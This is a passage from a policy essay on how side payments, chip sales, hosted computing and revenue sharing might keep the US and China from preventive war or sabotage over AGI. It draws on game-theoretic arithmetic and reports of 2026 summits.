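The danger of preventive war is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armies, rivals have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

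Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This changes who should pay whom. A laggard that might attack to stop the leader from reaching AGI is the declining side, and the leader could compensate it. But when the leader already has AGI and fears that the laggard will soon have it too, the leader is the declining side. A transfer to the laggard would then make sense only as a payment for restraint, because an unconditional gift of chips would speed up the power shift that the leader fears.

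Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to act much more readily. In 2025 they argued that the great powers already live under "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes sabotage methods ranging from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical damage to AI infrastructure. They believe this threat will deter states from attempting a monopoly, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack.

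The two views are partly compatible, since a government that would never start a war over AI might still order a cyberattack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes disagreement about how much a cyberattack could achieve.

A payment to a laggard must be large enough to deter sabotage. In an invented example, the laggard would lose 10 if the leader completed its project. Sabotage would cost the laggard 1 and have a 40 percent chance of stopping the project, which would reduce its expected loss from 10 to 7. If the laggard would always forfeit the transfer by sabotaging the project, the transfer must be worth at least 3. But a cyberattack may leave no clear culprit. If the leader could identify the saboteur only half the time, the laggard would forfeit the transfer only half the time, so the transfer would have to be worth at least 6.

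Backup data centres could make the payment unnecessary. If they cut the chance of successful sabotage to 10 percent, the laggard would expect to lose 10 whether it acted or not. The RAND research recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" for this reason. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. A leader can take these steps without anyone's agreement. They have a drawback for the laggard, because the leader has less reason to share anything with it once it can no longer interfere.

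In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival, because the finished system might be able to disable the rival's nuclear forces. The rival might attack data centres and chip factories with conventional or cyber weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

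Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the assumption that governments understand this. The project might stay secret, though its size makes that unlikely. Or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves, in which case the United States could easily lose. A successful side payment would be a fourth way, since the rival would know superintelligence was coming and still prefer to wait.

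Their argument depends on assumptions they take from their opponents and do not defend. If those assumptions are right, money may be a poor form of payment. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent will want something that helps it survive, which a yearly income from its conqueror would not do.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives another reason to doubt that a preventive war is likely: policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. That reason may be getting weaker. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), President Trump said he and President Xi had discussed superintelligence in November and were both very interested in it. But they did not define it, and Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the conversation is weak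 evidence that either government expects a decisive weapon.

According to the same paper, China is probably not racing towards superintelligence, judging by its public statements and actions. Its greater concern is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate seems reasonable for a war that begins over AI alone, but it is less reassuring about sabotage or a crisis in which AI is one motive among several. A payment could weaken the AI motive, but it would not resolve the dispute over Taiwan.

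### What rivals can see and what they cannot

A data centre that can train a leading model is huge and uses as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find it and missiles can hit it. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

A rival can estimate how many chips a data centre holds, but not which algorithms run on them or how capable the resulting models are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that even developers' own tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same data centres and each conclude that it would win a war.

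Suppose a company testing an unreleased model finds mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and tells only its own government. A foreign government estimating the first country's strength would have no way to account for this capability.

If the company then announced the discovery but withheld its methods, rivals would know that the ability existed but not how far it went. The company could prove more only by giving details, which would help others exploit the weaknesses or fix them. Japan faced the same problem with Russia in 1904. But the secret might not last long, since a foreign developer with a similar model could find the same weaknesses.

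The size of the American lead is uncertain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. He had reason to make it sound large. This matters because, in Stafford and Trager's model, a difference of one discovery could decide whether a pact was possible.

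### Who would give what, and for which promise

Writers on AI have proposed several kinds of sharing, and they differ in who pays and what the payment is for.

| Proposal | Who gives | What they give | What they get in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | Countries that lead in AI | Computing power, access to AI systems or part of the proceeds | The receivers follow safety protocols |
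| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Whichever of the United States and China wins the race | A share of the benefits, and respect for the loser's sovereignty | The same promise from the other side, made before either knows who will win |
| Stafford and Trager | The leader | Its older discoveries | The laggard stops its research |
| Patell and Guest | The leader | Valuable chips placed abroad, which it loses if it attacks | The rival has less reason to fear its rise |

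Some writers would go further and replace national projects with a single international one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this idea with the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy and predicts that it would meet some of the same obstacles. A joint project, if it worked, would remove the power shift instead of compensating anyone for it. But each country would have to give up its own project before it could be sure the others had done the same.

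The pact in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, unlike the others, doesn't require either side to admit that it is behind. Neither knows who will win, so both can accept the same terms. A simple calculation, based on a model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), shows how much such a pact could achieve if both sides believed in it. In the model, two states can either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing is assumed to carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone, and a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage over the loser shrinks.

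Suppose two evenly matched states want a prize worth 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning it safely later, so each expects 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins, so it expects 0.85 minus 15 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. Both will pause only if that loss is at least 2.3, more than twice the value of winning. If the winner has to give the loser 30 percent of the prize, racing alone is worth less, while a pause is still worth 0.5. Both will then pause if the loss is at least about 0.6.

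The weakness of proposals to share AI is that the winner shares only after it has won, when nobody can force it to. But Roussel and colleagues' result can be read more broadly to mean that racing becomes less attractive when anything credibly reduces what the winner gains at the loser's expense, including defences the loser already has.

Katzke and Futerman would dispute that payment is the main problem. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. If so, neither side needs compensation, only proof that the other has stopped. They think inspectors could provide this proof because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This seems optimistic, since the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to the public, and the same data centres can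 serve both purposes.

### Talks and chip sales in late 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

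Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither report explains how either country would check the other's compliance. The warning channel was not yet working a few days before the meeting, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

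None of these reported terms is a side payment for restraint in AI. The closest is the exchange of testing methods, which resembles the safety cooperation that Ding describes between the Cold War superpowers. Such an exchange requires little sacrifice from the giver and may prevent accidents, but it does not compensate anyone for a loss of power. The two governments also agreed to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Both countries will benefit from the reductions, and neither appears to have made them conditional on anything to do with AI.

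Trump has ruled out broader sharing for now. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Bessent said afterwards that it would restrict such sales. Washington is also building a group of partners. VOA reports that the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in November to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groups. Sharing benefits among partners does not reassure the country outside the group, and may worry it more.

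Earlier, the American government had loosened its controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The H200 decision was commercial, however, and such sales should not be counted as benefit sharing.

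Suppose Chinese companies pay $10 billion for chips that are worth $12 billion to them. They gain $2 billion, so the sale can serve as a side payment of at most that amount. Yet China receives all the computing power, with whatever military uses it has. A sale at close to the market price is therefore nearly as dangerous as giving the chips away, but offers China far less inducement. Even the $2 billion is a payment for restraint only if China knows that breaking a particular promise will end the sales.

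Export controls give the United States something to offer. It could relax them step by step in return for commitments it can check, and each new restriction adds to what it could later concede. But the restrictions also widen the gap that a declining rival would fear, and they are useful in bargaining only if the United States is prepared to lift them.

### Three designs compared

In each of the three designs below, the leading state gives the lagging state something: a fixed share of the revenue from AI, hosted computing that the leading state can cut off, or chips shipped outright.

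| | Share of revenue | Hosted computing | Chips shipped outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is declining? | Can compensate a declining laggard, but only if it arrives early | Suits a laggard that the leader is paying for restraint | Reassures a declining laggard, but alarms a leader that fears losing a monopoly |
| Is the sum enough? | Most of it may come too late | Only if the leader charges well below the market price | The value arrives at once |
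| What does it do to power? | Depends on what the money can buy | Adds little strength for an immediate attack | Adds strength both now and later |
| What does the offer reveal? | A generous share may mean that the leader expects little revenue | The host may learn what the receiver is working on | The leader probably has better chips |
| Would cheating be seen? | Hidden revenue would be hard to find | A cut-off is obvious, but secret work elsewhere is not | Deliveries are easy to count, but later use is not |

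A promise to share revenue stops being credible once the leader is too strong to attack, which may happen before most of the money is due. Suppose the leader promises the laggard 5 percent of its AI revenue for five years, and that revenue is $100 billion this year and doubles every year. The laggard would receive $155 billion in total. But if the leader becomes too strong to attack after two years, only the first $15 billion is credible, less than a tenth of the total. The leader could pay more at the start, but it would then be paying a fixed sum rather than a share of revenue.

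Offering a percentage has the advantage that the two sides don't need to agree in advance on how valuable AI will be. It also changes what a generous offer implies. In the two-period illustration, an unusually large sum suggested that a large power shift was coming. A large percentage could instead suggest a small one, because it costs the leader little if the leader expects AI to earn little. The leader may also offer a large percentage because it does not intend to keep paying.

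Revenue is also a poor measure of power. The models that matter most to a rival may be unreleased, and unreleased models earn nothing from customers. A leader that used its best systems only for military research could honestly report low revenue.

A laggard that pays the full market rate for hosted computing loses little when the leader cuts it off, because it also stops paying. Only the subsidy gives it a reason to keep the peace. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a transfer that the receiver would lose by attacking can be much smaller than one it would keep and still prevent an attack, so even a moderate subsidy may do more to prevent war than a larger gift of chips.

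The lagging state may still refuse, because it would have to run its work on machines its rival controls and could expect the rival to look for secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms inspections. Here, the lagging state bears the risk. Placing the machines in a third country would help if each side trusted the owner not to spy for the other or cut off service at the other's request.

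Shipping chips is the most convincing way for a leader to show that it does not want to leave its rival helpless. The laggard has the chips before the power shift and can keep them whatever the leader does later, so the leader can't punish cheating by taking them back. The leader can count the chips it delivers, but the laggard can then move them to a secret site or use them to train a model for cyberattacks.

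Sending chips to a rival may also make the two sides too evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is strongest when rivals are nearly equal, because each can still hope to win by cutting corners. A leader would therefore have to send enough chips to reduce its rival's fear of domination, but not so many that the rival thinks it could win. Nobody knows how many that is without a reliable measure of the gap between them.

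None of the three designs would reveal whether the laggard had a secret AI project at home. In Debs and Monteiro's model, improving detection from poor to fair hardly reduced the risk of war, so a host that monitored only its own machines might gain little. If the fear is that the laggard will arm, hosted computing looks best, provided inspectors can also look elsewhere. If the fear is instead that the laggard will attack because it is about to be left behind, it will probably want some chips of its own. The leader could send these in small batches and host the rest, so that no single delivery gave the laggard a decisive capability and the laggard still had something to lose.

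### Who decides, and who pays

The argument so far treats each country as a single decision-maker with one budget. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers this somewhat accurate for China but notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. It argues that the American government would probably take a larger role if China began to sabotage AI projects, so the assumption is still reasonable in some cases.

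That reply works better for threats than for payments. A government may well take charge after an attack, but a transfer has to come before one, while the companies are still making most of the decisions. The companies own the chips and earn the revenue, and the government would need new laws to give part of that revenue to a rival. A legislature could block the money, as Congress did when the United States owed tribute to the Barbary States. Chips are easier to transfer because the government already controls which ones can be exported, and the sellers are happy to export them. But the sellers would profit whether or not China kept its promises, so they would probably oppose a cut-off.

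Companies may also influence how threatening a rival seems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the American technology industry, which knows more about AI than the government does and may gain from exaggerating the danger. A government that relied on the industry's estimates could misjudge whether it needed to offer a side payment.

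A payer also cannot count on leaders to accept any offer that leaves them slightly better off than fighting. In laboratory experiments, many people rejected offers that were worth more than fighting. The practical response is to offer more than the minimum, if the payer can afford it, though this does not help with a leader who will not trade on any terms.

### If nobody knows what AI will do to power

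A more basic objection is that all the sums depend on a power shift that nobody can measure. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts consider whether AGI will upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons in more hands. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the deterrence that has kept the superpowers from fighting each other. Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI has much less to fear, and a large payment would be a waste.

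But uncertainty alone does not cause war. If both sides are equally unsure, they can bargain over what they expect on average. Roussel and colleagues find that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive, since neither side can be confident of winning a race. Governments act on what they believe, so a false belief that AI will be decisive could start a war just as a true one could.

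Clark points out that informing leaders about the power of AI may make them more willing to attack. An offer to share AI for the sake of peace carries the same risk because it also signals that AI is powerful. A rival that had been treating AI as an ordinary industry might wonder what the leading state knew.

The case is harder when the two sides disagree about how far power will shift. In the two-period illustration, the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and it needs a payment of 0.3 not to attack. Suppose the declining side believes this but the rising side expects the chance to fall only to 0.6. The rising side then thinks its rival could expect 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from a war in the second period, after the cost of fighting, and so could claim that much of the second prize. Adding the whole first prize gives 1.3, which is what the rival expects from attacking now. The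 rising side therefore offers no side payment, and the declining side attacks.

A conditional payment could exploit the disagreement. The rising side could deposit 0.3 with a third party, which would give the money to the declining side if the shift turned out to be large and return it if the shift was small. Each side expects to end up with the money, so the rising side expects to pay little for a deal that the declining side considers sufficient. But someone would have to judge how far power had shifted, which is difficult when the most capable models are secret. The money would also have to be held where the rising side could not seize it, even if AI had made that side as powerful as its rival feared.
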